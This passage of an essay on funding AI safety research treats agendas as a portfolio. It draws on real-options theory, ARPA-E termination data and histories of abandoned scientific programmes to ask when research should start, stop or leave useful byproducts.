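Dung and Mai based the entries on argument and published work and ran no experiments of their own. For example, they think collusion threatens RLAIF because one AI rates another, whereas people supply the ratings in RLHF. They mark RLHF as open to emergent misalignment because experimenters have produced it in models trained that way. They had no such evidence for RLAIF, so they inferred the same weakness from its similarity to RLHF.

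RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation fit easily into the way companies already train models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. A developer that used all three would still face five conditions under which all of them might fail. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better because the only weakness they share is bad generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining those two, though they knew of no leading model trained with debate and consider it an open question whether debate works in practice. They also argue that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one with common weaknesses.

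That advice is right in principle, as the 5.8% agenda illustrates, but the table is weak evidence about which techniques to favour. A × marks a possible failure but does not give its probability, which is needed to calculate a correlation. Dung and Mai also chose general conditions that might affect many techniques and left out weaknesses specific to one, such as debate's need for true claims to be easier to defend than false ones, so some overlap was likely. Their table and text also disagree in places. The text says that AIs trained by iterated amplification may deceive or collude, which would give that technique four weaknesses instead of the two marked in the table. Dung and Mai call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and offer it as a proof of concept.

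### Portfolios in AI safety

Researchers were already describing AI safety as a portfolio in 2017. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, sorted safety teams by their assumptions. The main one was how closely future AI would resemble the systems of the time. Teams that expected a close resemblance tended to run experiments on existing systems, and those that didn't tended to work on theory. Teams also differed on three other points:

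- how abstractly to treat a problem, from writing explicit ethical rules to having an AI work out what people would want
- whether to define a concept such as "side effect" directly or have the AI learn it from data
- whether advanced AI would be one unified system or many separately trained parts.

Krakovna thought the field was neglecting modular systems, less popular algorithms and the possibility that future AI will moderately resemble existing AI. By this reasoning, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controversial theoretical work was valuable because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. Krakovna specified that the assumptions must be "reasonable", which is a necessary condition because an agenda can easily be unique by assuming something very unlikely.

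Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Krakovna at Google DeepMind. The company's 2025 safety plan assumes that the current paradigm will continue, which puts it near the high-resemblance end of Krakovna's scale. One laboratory can reasonably plan this way if other groups cover the alternatives, but someone has to fund those groups for the field as a whole to have a portfolio.

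Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described a different kind of portfolio, meant to cover several possibilities for how hard the problem is. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, preventing a catastrophe takes a major scientific effort that can succeed. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic planned to develop better techniques for making AI safe and better tests of how safe it is. If the problem was hard but solvable, the techniques might prevent a catastrophe and the tests would show whether they had worked. If it was unsolvable, the failure of the techniques would be important evidence of that, and the tests could help persuade others to stop building such systems.

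Anthropic's plan gives its research a use even if the hope of making advanced AI safe fails. The main difficulty, which the company warned about, is that the most pessimistic scenarios may look optimistic until very powerful AI exists, in which case the evidence would come late. Arb Research's list of Anthropic's public agendas at the end of 2025 includes newer documents, one of them on research directions, and an entry labelled "an old vague view", which is apparently this essay. The three scenarios are therefore better read as a record of Anthropic's thinking in 2023 than as its current plan.

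A long list of agendas can hide how unevenly people are spread over them. In its review, Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, which includes RLHF and RLAIF. It estimates 10 to 50 for unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge or behaviour from a model, and 30 to 60 in its entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), which uses simple tools for reading networks to work on specific safety problems. Safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five large developers it compares.

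These are rough guesses by people who spent about two hours on each agenda. Still, the largest group has at least eight times as many people as either of the others, and the techniques it works on share many weaknesses, according to Dung and Mai. That does not prove that the field has its priorities wrong. Companies pay for much of this work because it improves their products, so a foundation could not move those 500 people to debate. It controls only its own money, and the crowding is a reason to spend that money on other agendas.

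### When the byproducts fail too

Byproducts add less protection than they seem to if they depend on the same assumption as the agenda that produced them. Suppose the lie-detector company's agenda is one of the five that need future AI to resemble today's. The company has written software for recording activations, and if the assumption holds, the software would raise the chance that one of the other four agendas succeeds by 2 percentage points. If the assumption is false, the software and the other four agendas are all useless.

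Residual value counts only if the company's agenda fails, and that failure is evidence against the assumption, lowering its probability from 50% to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.9, or 44%. The software therefore adds an average of 0.9 points when the agenda fails, and the break-even condition for making byproducts should use this figure. If asked how useful the software would be, the other teams are likely to give an answer closer to 2, because they will naturally describe its use if their own agendas work.

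The company's labelled conversations may keep more of their value, because a team that monitors only text could still use them. But the foundation has to check that such a team exists and would still have funding. If all five agendas depend on one donor and that donor withdraws, the conversations may remain on a public website with nobody left to use them.

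## When does the freedom to stop make an agenda worth starting?

So far the foundation has had to fund each agenda in full or not at all. In practice it can often pay for a small first stage and look at the result before deciding about the rest. The first payment buys a real option, which is the right, but not the duty, to make a later investment. According to Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, Stewart Myers coined the term in 1977 by analogy with financial options. Someone who owns an option on a share can buy the share later at an agreed price. If the share does badly, the owner lets the option lapse and loses only the price of the option. Real options work the same way for investments such as factories and research programmes. Depending on what investors learn, they may be able to wait, expand or otherwise change the scale of the work, switch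 to something else, or abandon it.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made an early version of the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that waits can still clear a forest later, but if it clears the forest and then learns that it was worth more standing, it cannot undo the decision. Losing the chance to use later information is therefore a reason against clearing the forest, even for a government that doesn't mind risk. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applied this kind of reasoning to companies' investments in general.

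Waiting helps only if the uncertainty will resolve by itself. *Real Options* (Li, James and colleagues, 2007), a review of the field, contrasts such uncertainty with technical uncertainty, which shrinks only when somebody does the work and so gives a reason to start. Rita McGrath (1997) treated a company's research spending as the price of an option, and the cost of bringing the product to market as the price of exercising it. The lie-detector company faces both kinds of uncertainty. If it waits a year, it may learn whether developers still use the same sort of network, but it won't learn whether models represent lies in one consistent way unless someone runs the experiments.

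### A two-stage example

Suppose the company splits its agenda into two stages. The first costs 1 and trains detectors on simple lies, then tests them on slightly harder ones. There is a 20% chance that the results look promising. The second stage costs 8 and tries to build a detector that catches complicated lies in realistic conversations. Such a detector would be worth 50. The chance of getting one is 50% after a promising first stage and 2% after a poor one.

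If the foundation commits to both stages at the start, the overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 11.6%. The expected return is 5.8 and the cost is 9, so the agenda is worth −3.2 and the foundation should turn it down.

Now suppose the foundation can stop after the first stage. After a promising result, the second stage is worth 0.5 × 50 − 8 = 17, so the foundation pays for it. After a poor result, it is worth 0.02 × 50 − 8 = −7, so the foundation stops. The whole agenda is then worth −1 + 0.2 × 17 = 2.4. Its chance of success is a little lower than before, but the foundation avoids an expected loss of 7 in 80% of cases.

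The freedom to stop would be useless if the first stage were uninformative. If the chance of success stayed at 11.6% whatever the result, the second stage would always be worth −2.2, and the foundation would have spent 1 for nothing. Li and colleagues cite a general result from 1981, by Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman, that a project with a negative expected value can be worth starting if early work reduces the uncertainty and the investor can stop partway.

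Byproducts make stopping more attractive. Suppose that when the agenda stops after a poor result, the staff have time to finish and release their labelled conversations, which are worth 2. If they go on to the second stage, they never release them. The agenda is now worth 2.4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0. In the real-options literature, the counterpart of residual value is salvage value, which is what a company can recover by selling its assets or putting them to another use. Li and colleagues explain that a higher salvage value makes the option to abandon a project worth more. It also raises the standard for continuing. In this example, the foundation should pay for the second stage only if its chance of success is above 20%, compared with 16% without the dataset.

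All of this assumes that the foundation stops when results are poor. If it continues half of the agendas with poor results, then in those cases it loses 7 on the second stage and does not get the dataset. The value falls from 4.0 to 0.4.

| What the foundation does | Value of the agenda |
|---|---|
| Commits to both stages at the start | −3.2 |
| Stops after a poor result | 2.4 |
| Stops after a poor result and gets byproducts worth 2 | 4.0 |
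| Means to do the same, but half of the agendas with poor results carry on | 0.4 |

### Why failing projects carry on

The figure of a half is invented, but Adner and Levinthal give reasons to expect many failing projects to continue in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004). They argue that a real option gets its value from the investor being able to abandon the project, so paying in instalments saves nothing if the investor always pays the next one.

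Deciding whether to abandon a share option is easier than deciding whether to abandon a research project. The option's owner can look up the share's price at any time and has to decide by a fixed date, whereas a research project has no quoted price and usually no expiry date. A research team also changes the value of its project by working on it, while the option's owner cannot change what the share is worth.

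An experiment can show that a technology works, but it can't show that a failed technology would still fail after another year of work or in a different use. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure". A product that fails in one market may suit another, even one that played no part in the decision to start, and a team that misses a technical target can try a different method. The more freedom a team has to change its methods and aims, the harder it is to say when the project should end.

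People inside an organisation also have different stakes in the decision to stop. Adner and Levinthal distinguish "holding the option" from "being the option". An executive who oversees many projects can drop one with little personal consequence. The managers of that project may damage their careers by giving it up, and they may not know what else the organisation could do with the money. Their dedication makes success more likely but makes them poor judges of when to stop. Staff at one high-technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about its "death row", a set of projects that the firm had formally recognised it should end but kept reprieving.

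Their remedy is to make projects less flexible. Before the work begins, the organisation specifies which methods and markets the team may try, and sets milestones and strict deadlines. They concede that an organisation with such rigid rules may waste what it discovers in a project that failed at its original aim, so they think real options suit well-specified investments, such as an overseas factory, better than the open-ended development of a new technology.

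Most AI safety agendas are open-ended, and byproducts make them more so. Suppose the company's detectors miss complicated lies. The team could propose reading a different part of the network, detecting flattery instead of lies, or turning its labelled conversations into a public test. Any of these might be a good idea, but each also gives the team a respectable reason to keep its staff and budget, and an agenda with a large residual value will always have more such reasons.

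In the example, the byproducts raise the agenda's value from 2.4 to 4.0 with perfect stopping. But if they lead more than 22% of the agendas with poor results to carry on, the foundation would have been better off without them. A dataset worth 2 can justify the cost of finishing the dataset, but not spending 8 on a detector with a 2% chance of working. If the team wants to build a public test, its proposal should compete with other teams' proposals for public tests. The company could also release the conversations as soon as the first stage ends, whatever the result. With that early release, the foundation would get 1.6 instead of 0.4 if half of the agendas with poor results still carried on.

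Some persistence is reasonable. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, describes "rational escalation" when there are sunk costs, meaning money already spent that cannot be recovered. Suppose the company has spent 6 of the 8 that the second stage costs. With only 2 left to pay, finishing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 4%, or above 8% if stopping would still yield the dataset. An agenda that was not worth continuing at the start of the second stage may therefore be worth finishing near its end, and stopping saves the most money if it happens before the large expense.

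Li and colleagues add that waiting to quit can be sensible when conditions might improve, especially if restarting would be expensive. They describe experiments by Jennifer Bragger and colleagues (1998) in which people running a simulated marketing project took longer to quit and invested more often when their feedback was more variable. This fits both the theory of real options and the psychological theory that people keep investing in failing projects when the evidence is ambiguous. An outside observer would likewise have trouble telling whether a research team that continues despite ambiguous results is being patient or stubborn.

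### The reply and the rejoinder

*Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, a reply by McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow in the same issue of the journal, objects that abandonment is only one source of an option's value. The owner of a power station that can burn several fuels has the option to switch between them, whether or not the station ever closes. In their view, an investment has option value if it creates future choices and gives the investor better access to them than others have. Adner and Levinthal's definition would exclude many investments that do both.

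McGrath and colleagues also think that criteria fixed at the start leave out what people learn along the way. They imagine a company that sends a ship up an unexplored river to look for gold. The captain chooses a course as islands and waterfalls come into view, then learns that the gold lies much nearer the coast than anyone expected. The company ends up reaching it by railway instead of by boat, which a rule written before the voyage could not have anticipated.

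They blame bad management, not the theory, for projects that nobody can stop. They attribute expensive failures such as Iridium, a satellite telephone venture, and Webvan, an online grocer, to a lack of disciplined options reasoning. They list practices that help organisations stop projects, such as announcing a spending limit, having different people start and evaluate a project, and making failure less threatening to those involved.

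McGrath worked with a company that planned a large, irreversible investment in services for Bluetooth, then a new wireless technology, on the assumption that millions of devices would use it within three years. The team redesigned its plan to test as many assumptions as possible at low cost, starting with small markets where customers would pay for the technology as it was. The company later closed the separate venture and added the project to an existing business. McGrath and colleagues say that the small initial commitment made this change easier.

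They are right that the freedom to switch is valuable, and the two-stage example can include it. Suppose the company could switch to a text-only monitor after a poor first stage. This would cost 4 and have a 14% chance of a success worth 50, for a net value of 3. Stopping would leave a dataset worth 2, so the option to switch raises the value of the whole agenda from 4.0 to 4.8. But the 14% estimate will probably come from the team that wants to continue. If the true chance is 4%, switching loses 2 and the agenda is worth 0.8. A new use therefore adds value only if someone judges it as strictly as they would a new proposal.

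Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, replied that their critics had treated a strategic trade-off as a problem of implementation. Some investments give access to a known list of opportunities, while others are experiments that keep revealing new ones. An organisation can stop such an experiment efficiently only by giving up some of what it might have discovered, and good management does not remove that loss.

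The rejoinder is persuasive on this point. The practices that McGrath and colleagues recommend include performance targets and spending limits, which are similar to the controls that Adner and Levinthal propose and restrict a team's freedom in the same way. McGrath and colleagues have the better argument about definitions, since a switch can be valuable even if nothing ends. But an estimate is still wrong if it assumes a project will stop when it won't. An agenda estimated to be worth 4.0 is worth only 0.4 if half of its failures continue. The wider debate also continues. Chintakananda, McIntyre and Tong (2024), in *Real Options*, write that challenges remain over the strategic value of real options and how to use them.

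### What a stopping rule costs

Research has no expiry date of its own. A stopping rule supplies one by setting, in advance, a condition that the research must meet by a certain date to continue. This lets the team decide while it has less to lose and before it has thought of new uses for a failed method. Without a rule, supporters of a failing agenda can always justify continuing by showing that it might still work.

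However, a stopping rule will sometimes end good work. In the two-stage example, stopping after a promising first stage loses 15, the difference between a second stage worth 17 and a dataset worth 2. Continuing after a poor first stage loses only 9, but poor results are four times as common. If a strict rule ended every agenda with a poor result and half of the promising ones, the foundation would still get 2.5, compared with 0.4 if it continued all the promising ones and half of the poor ones.

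This conclusion depends heavily on how much success is worth, and just as much on the 2% chance of success after a poor result. If a working detector were worth 500 instead of 50, the second stage would be worth 2 even after a poor result, the same as stopping and keeping the dataset. The freedom to stop would then add nothing, and a rule that ended promising agendas by mistake would do great damage. But if the true chance after a poor result were one in a thousand, the foundation should stop even if success were worth 500. People who disagree about stopping rules may therefore actually be disagreeing about how much success is worth, or about how much a poor early result counts against an agenda.

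McGrath and colleagues' objection about learning is weaker if an independent person can revise the stopping rule when the team discovers something unexpected. That person needs enough expertise to recognise a real discovery, and should gain nothing from the agenda continuing. Such people are scarce in a field as small as AI safety, where the best-qualified judge of an agenda has often worked on it or on a rival.

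### Do funders that can stop projects actually do so?

Research on real options has concentrated on how investments begin. McGrath and Nerkar (2004), in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, studied a large sample of pharmaceutical patents and found that companies' investments were consistent with options reasoning. Their evidence concerns opening options, not letting them lapse. Li and colleagues wrote in 2007 that researchers had hardly explored whether firms abandon projects as the theory predicts. They also describe a study by Jeffrey Reuer and Michael Leiblein (2000) of whether companies with more foreign operations and international joint ventures suffered less from below-target performance. These companies should have had more freedom to switch or withdraw, but the study did not find that they were better protected.

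Some of the most detailed evidence on stopping research projects comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which the US government created to fund energy technologies too risky for industry. ARPA-E has given $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects, according to AAU (2026), an association of research universities. The agency's programme directors can change a project's milestones, budget and length, or end it early.

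The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) examined the agency's first six years, using internal records that Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analysed. Awards averaged $2.3 million. Each quarter, a programme director rated every project green if it was meeting its milestones, yellow if it had missed some but could recover, and red if it had missed major ones and might not recover. Across all quarters, 55% of the ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. The ratings tended to persist:

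| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

ARPA-E ended only 25 of the 440 completed projects early, or just under 6%. Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile* reported that the acting director gave a similar figure in 2014, 18 of 362 funded projects. Directors more often expanded projects than ended them early, and on average they added $0.2 million to a project's budget and half a year to its length.

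Adner and Levinthal predicted that organisations that really use options would abandon projects earlier and more often than others. ARPA-E's early-termination rate of 6% looks low for an agency that deliberately takes risks, but the agency had little reason to stop most projects, since 61% of those in the records never had a red quarter. If the same share holds for the completed projects, about 170 of them were red at least once, and ARPA-E ended around one in seven of these early. The agency sets aside the money for a whole project at the start, and projects typically last two or three years, so an award may be closer to the first stage of the two-stage example than to the second. The larger decision comes afterwards, when companies or other agencies choose whether to pay for further development.

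All but three of the projects that the agency ended early had a red rating in their last quarter. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues report in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018) that the agency was far more likely to terminate projects that missed major milestones, and tended to give larger budgets to well-rated ones. Goldstein and Kearney found in *Know when to fold ‘em* (2020) that changes to projects were more sensitive to poor performance than to strong performance. This is some evidence that programme directors use their power to limit losses.

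ARPA-E has no automatic rule for ending projects, such as stopping any project rated red for two quarters in a row. The National Academies defend this because a project might fall behind when its leader is ill and then catch up. The table seems to support them, since about a third of red projects had a better rating a quarter later, but some of these recoveries may reflect an easier test instead of better research. Directors could change the milestones, and at least 45% of projects had one added or deleted. The agency's database often failed to record changes to an existing milestone's target or date, and the National Academies could not tell whether milestone changes caused rating changes. Adner and Levinthal describe the same difficulty, in which a director who adjusts a target in light of what the team has learned may be using new information well or just delaying the project's end.

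Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects with a reduced budget or a shorter timeline were less likely to produce short-term outputs than other projects that ended up a similar size. Directors may have correctly identified the weaker projects, or the cuts may have taken away the time teams needed to write up their results or file a patent. The records aren't enough to tell what the projects would have achieved without the cuts. If the lost time was even partly responsible, ending a project early can destroy byproducts as well as save money. A funder that wants the labelled conversations should set aside some money to finish them. If that costs 0.5, the agenda in the two-stage example is worth 3.6 instead of 4.0, which is still much better than letting half of the failures run on.

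Some evidence also favors leaving researchers alone. Azoulay and colleagues describe an earlier study of biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which lets them change direction freely. These scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose grants from the US National Institutes of Health specified their aims in advance. The National Academies cite Gustavo Manso's work on incentives (2011), which suggests that strict termination for failure suits improving known methods, while exploration needs tolerance for early failure and a long time horizon. If researchers expect to lose their funding after one bad year, they may avoid projects that could fail early.

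Azoulay and colleagues think ARPA-E's approach suits research with a clear mission, measurable goals and a technology that is still largely unexplored. They doubt it would suit a goal such as understanding the human brain, because progress towards it is too hard to measure. Work on a lie detector fits their description, since a funder can measure what share of complicated lies it catches. An agenda to understand how neural networks think is more like the brain example, and a milestone for it might measure something irrelevant. Here, a funder could fix the total budget in advance and let the researchers decide how to spend it. That limits the loss without anyone having to prove that the agenda has failed, provided the funder treats any request for more money as a new proposal.

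## What did abandoned programmes in other fields leave behind?

ARPA-E's records stop soon after each award ends, so they cannot show whether anyone still used a project's tools twenty years later. Older programmes in other sciences are more useful here, because historians have had time to trace what became of the tools, the data and the people. The six cases in this section range from a Victorian theory of matter to a particle collider that the US Congress cancelled during construction.

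### Vortex atoms and knot tables

In January 1867 the Edinburgh physicist Peter Guthrie Tait showed his friend William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, a box that blew smoke rings. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved in 1858 that such a ring would last forever in a frictionless fluid. Within weeks Thomson proposed that atoms are vortex rings in a perfect fluid that fills all space. The rings' permanence would explain why atoms do not wear out, and their vibrations might explain why each element gives off light of particular colours. He thought that a sodium atom might be two linked rings, since sodium has a double yellow line in its spectrum.

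No experiment refuted the theory that atoms are vortex rings. Kragh (2002), in *The Vortex Atom*, follows it from 1867 to about 1898 and calls its end "abandonment by exhaustion". Thomson lost confidence in about 1887, after he had tried for years to prove that the rings were stable and still could not explain gravity or magnetism. Others kept repairing the theory. In 1896 George FitzGerald calculated that, in the theory's simplest form, a mercury atom would have about 2,800 times the volume of a hydrogen atom. This was plainly wrong, so he suggested that heavy atoms might be thicker rings. His repair is an example of what Adner and Levinthal call the impossibility of proving failure.

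Thomson's vortex theory of atoms left behind a set of tables of knots. A vortex can be knotted as well as linked, and Tait wrote that the theory had led him to knots. He also tried to match knots with elements, so a popular article from APS, the American Physical Society, is partly right to describe him as taking up the challenge of a "knot-based periodic table". But he began classifying knots only in 1876, and Kragh thinks the theory gave him a way into the subject more than a use for it. The second and third of Tait's three main papers on knots, from 1884 and 1885, do not mention vortex atoms. By then he had written to Thomson, "I am going to smash Vortex-atoms", so he did much of the lasting work after he had stopped believing in the theory.

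Tait listed the knots with up to seven crossings. With help from Thomas Kirkman and Charles Little, the tables reached ten crossings by 1900, according to Przytycki's *History of Knot Theory* (2007). None of the three could prove that two knots in the tables were different. The methods for that came from Henri Poincaré's work on topology, which began in 1895. By the 1920s mathematicians could confirm that the tables were essentially correct, Daniel Silver writes in *American Scientist* (2006). Tait had also relied on three principles that mathematicians proved only after Vaughan Jones found a new way to tell knots apart in 1984. *Tait's conjectures and odd crossing number amphicheiral knots* (2007) reports that the tables had by then reached 17 crossings and millions of entries. Knot theory took about a century to find users outside mathematics, and Silver lists DNA research, fluid dynamics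 and solar physics among the fields that now use it.

Some of this would have appeared anyway. Johann Listing had published on knots in 1847, and when Tait finally obtained a copy, he found many of his own results in it. But Listing gave only a few examples and did not try to count the knots with a given number of crossings. Jones came to his discovery from a different part of mathematics. Knot theory probably did not depend on vortex atoms, but without them the tables might have come decades later.

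Thomson's work on his atoms had another byproduct, which is less well known than the knots but found a use sooner. He defined the circulation of a fluid, a measure of how fast a closed loop of it is turning, and proved that it never changes in a perfect fluid. Early in the twentieth century, engineers used circulation to explain how wings produce lift. Here too the counterfactual gain is modest, because Thomson's result condensed theorems Helmholtz had already proved.

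### Hilbert's programme

The German mathematician David Hilbert wanted to settle a dispute over whether reasoning about infinite collections was legitimate. In 1921 he proposed to write classical mathematics as formal systems, with explicit axioms and rules, and then to prove that these systems could never produce a contradiction. The proof had to be "finitary", meaning it could use only elementary operations on strings of symbols, which Hilbert considered beyond doubt. In 1928 he told an international congress that his colleagues had found such a proof for number theory, and that the proof for analysis, the theory behind calculus, lacked only an elementary lemma.

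Two years later Kurt Gödel announced the first of his incompleteness theorems, which he had discovered while trying to carry out part of the programme. The second theorem implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Every finitary method that Hilbert's group had used seemed to fit inside such a system, so those methods could not prove its consistency either. John von Neumann then found an error in the proof by Wilhelm Ackermann that Hilbert had relied on in 1928.

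Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, writes that mathematicians by no means abandoned Hilbert's programme. Paul Bernays, Hilbert's assistant, looked for ways to extend the finitary methods. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent, using one extra principle, a form of induction that continues beyond all the whole numbers and cannot be justified within arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, weakened versions of the original aim have been central to proof theory ever since.

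Hilbert's programme left three things behind. The first is proof theory, the mathematical study of proofs. The second is first-order logic in its modern form, the standard language for stating axioms. Zach traces it to Hilbert's lectures of 1917 and 1918, so it can't be credited entirely to the programme's central bet, which dates from 1921. The third is a question Hilbert's group hoped to answer by finding a procedure that decides whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. To do so, each had to define exactly what a procedure is, and their definitions became the foundation of computability theory.

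Other logicians used this work within a few years. Some decades later, computer scientists used Gentzen's ways of writing proofs in programming languages and proof-checking software. Avigad's *Proof Theory* (2017) lists applications in mathematics, computer science and philosophy. The programme did not need a large budget, since it consisted mostly of a few professors, assistants and students in Göttingen.

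The engineers who built ENIAC, the American wartime computer, did not need Turing's paper, which weakens the common story that the computer itself descends from Hilbert's programme. The theory of computation might also have appeared without Hilbert. Gottlob Frege, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had already created powerful formal systems for other reasons. And since Church and Turing reached the same answer within months of each other, anyone who saw the question clearly could probably have found it. Hilbert's largest contribution may have been to state the question so precisely that people could prove the answer was no.

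### The Special Virus Cancer Program

In 1964 the US National Cancer Institute created the Special Virus Leukemia Program, according to IrishHealthPro's *Cancer research the winding road to discovery*. The programme soon expanded to other cancers and changed its name. *Special Virus-Cancer Program*, a report from its eighth year, gives the initial budget as $10 million. The historian Robin Scheffler told the Cancer History Project that total spending would come to billions of dollars in today's money and that the effort was bigger than the Human Genome Project.

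The central bet was that viruses cause human cancers and that the NCI could find those viruses and make a vaccine. Scheffler expected to find that a discovery had prompted such heavy spending, but he found none in the medical literature, annual reports or testimony to Congress. Prominent virologists and doctors doubted that human cancer viruses existed. The programme's leaders argued that cancer was killing too many people for the NCI to wait until scientists agreed. They borrowed planning methods from defence and space projects and invested in every stage at once, from finding the virus to mass production. The recent success of the polio vaccine had made such a plan look realistic and left many polio virologists in need of a new problem.

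*State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) dates the cancer vaccine programmes from 1964 to 1978. They ended without producing the intended vaccine, but the hypothesis that viruses cause human cancer was partly right. Scientists now attribute roughly a tenth of the world's cancers to viruses, including hepatitis B and the papillomaviruses. Some of these links took decades more to establish, though, and most of the viruses were not the kind the programmes had come to focus on.

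That kind was the retroviruses, which store their genes as RNA and copy them into DNA inside the cell. Howard Temin and David Baltimore independently discovered the enzyme that does the copying, reverse transcriptase, in 1970. *Steve Oroszlan*, a colleague's memoir, describes how one team came to work on retroviruses. The team had money to test cancer patients for signs of a different group of viruses. When the result was negative, it needed a "rapid transition", and the programme paid for the new work. A scientist interviewed for an oral history at NIH, the US National Institutes of Health, recalls that many people learned retrovirus assays, cell culture and immunoassays there.

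Doctors recognised AIDS in 1981, three years after the Special Virus Cancer Program ended. *Insights into HIV-1 Reverse Transcriptase (RT) Inhibition and Drug Resistance* recounts that researchers found signs of reverse transcriptase in patients' white blood cells, which pointed to a retrovirus. According to the National Cancer Institute's *How Cancer Research Led to AIDS Breakthroughs*, its scientists then co-discovered HIV, showed that it causes AIDS, and developed the first blood test and the first effective drugs. The NCI credits its expertise in retroviruses partly to the programme. It also attributes these successes to the National Cancer Act of 1971, but the programme began seven years before the Act, which mainly gave it more money and authority.

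The NCI has an obvious interest in this story, and a French team at the Pasteur Institute was the first to isolate the virus, in 1983. That makes the NCI's own laboratories less essential, but the expertise may have been no less essential. Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery, had worked in a retrovirus laboratory at NIH in the 1970s. Scheffler believes that without the programme, research linking retroviruses to the genetics of cancer would probably not have happened "for quite a while". The case is weaker for the enzyme, since two laboratories found it in the same year.

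*Sixty Years at the Rega Institute* describes how one such byproduct was nearly lost. In the 1970s Erik De Clercq, a virologist in Belgium, found that an old drug called suramin blocks reverse transcriptase. He hoped it would treat leukaemia in mice, and when it failed he lost interest and left the results unpublished. Robert Gallo of the NCI happened to visit in 1977 and suggested that he submit them to a journal that Gallo edited. Because of that visit, the finding was available in 1984, when researchers badly wanted anything that might block the enzyme in HIV and Samuel Broder of the NCI telephoned De Clercq. Suramin did not become a useful AIDS drug, but work on it helped establish reverse transcriptase as a target.

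### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. Its main hypothesis was that the next important computers would run many processors in parallel and work by logical inference. Programmers would state facts and rules, and the machine would draw the conclusions. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives the cost for 1982 to 1992 as ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, and the staff as about 100 young engineers. The encyclopedia entry *Fifth Generation Computer* gives a cost of slightly less than ¥57 billion, or about $320 million, up to 1994. The yen totals are close, and the dollar figures differ mainly because the sources used different exchange rates.

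The researchers built working machines. But ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that few customers had a reason to buy special hardware for logic programs, and interest declined in the kind of AI those programs served. In the project's own *ICOT Evaluation Report*, one foreign computer scientist says most outside observers named the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure.

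Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, call that criticism mistaken because the aim was to do basic research for the benefit of the international community, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. This corrects the popular picture of a failed attempt to conquer the computer market. It does not settle whether the research succeeded, because the research could benefit the international community only if someone used it.

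Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for its large gains from parallel processing. The project also released much of its software for free. Yet according to the encyclopedia entry, the research lost momentum once the project ended. When multicore processors became common in the 2000s, programmers mostly extended the languages they already used.

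Of the project's byproducts, the people it trained have the best claim to have lasted. The *ICOT Evaluation Report* describes the training of a generation of computer scientists as a success that fewer observers had been in a position to notice. This is plausible, but the report was written by a sympathetic visitor as the project closed, too early to know what those scientists would do. The engineers also came largely from Japan's computer manufacturers, which would have employed and trained them anyway. Measuring the project's effect would require comparing their careers with those of similar engineers who stayed at the companies.

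The project may have had more influence through its rivals. Governments and companies in Europe and the United States started their own computing programmes partly because they feared falling behind Japan. That effect depended on people believing in the project's central bet, not on anything it made.

### The Protein Structure Initiative

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. The Protein Structure Initiative aimed to make the shapes of most proteins easy to obtain from their genetic sequences. NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences spent well over $700 million on it from 2000 to 2015. Its main hypothesis was that specialised centres could quickly work out the shape of at least one protein in each large family, and that computers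 could then model the other members by comparison with it.

The centres became faster and cheaper, but sequencing kept revealing new protein families, and models based on distantly related proteins were often too rough to be useful. Critics complained that the centres were solving the structures of proteins nobody had asked about. The institute redirected the programme towards biologists' own questions in 2010 and later decided not to renew it.

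The initiative left several thousand structures, all in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that dates from 1971. In 2020 AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind neural network trained on that archive's structures, predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as experiments do. This put the initiative's goal within reach by another method, five years after its funding ended. The centres also supplied many of the unpublished structures used to test prediction programs in CASP, the regular contest in which AlphaFold demonstrated its accuracy.

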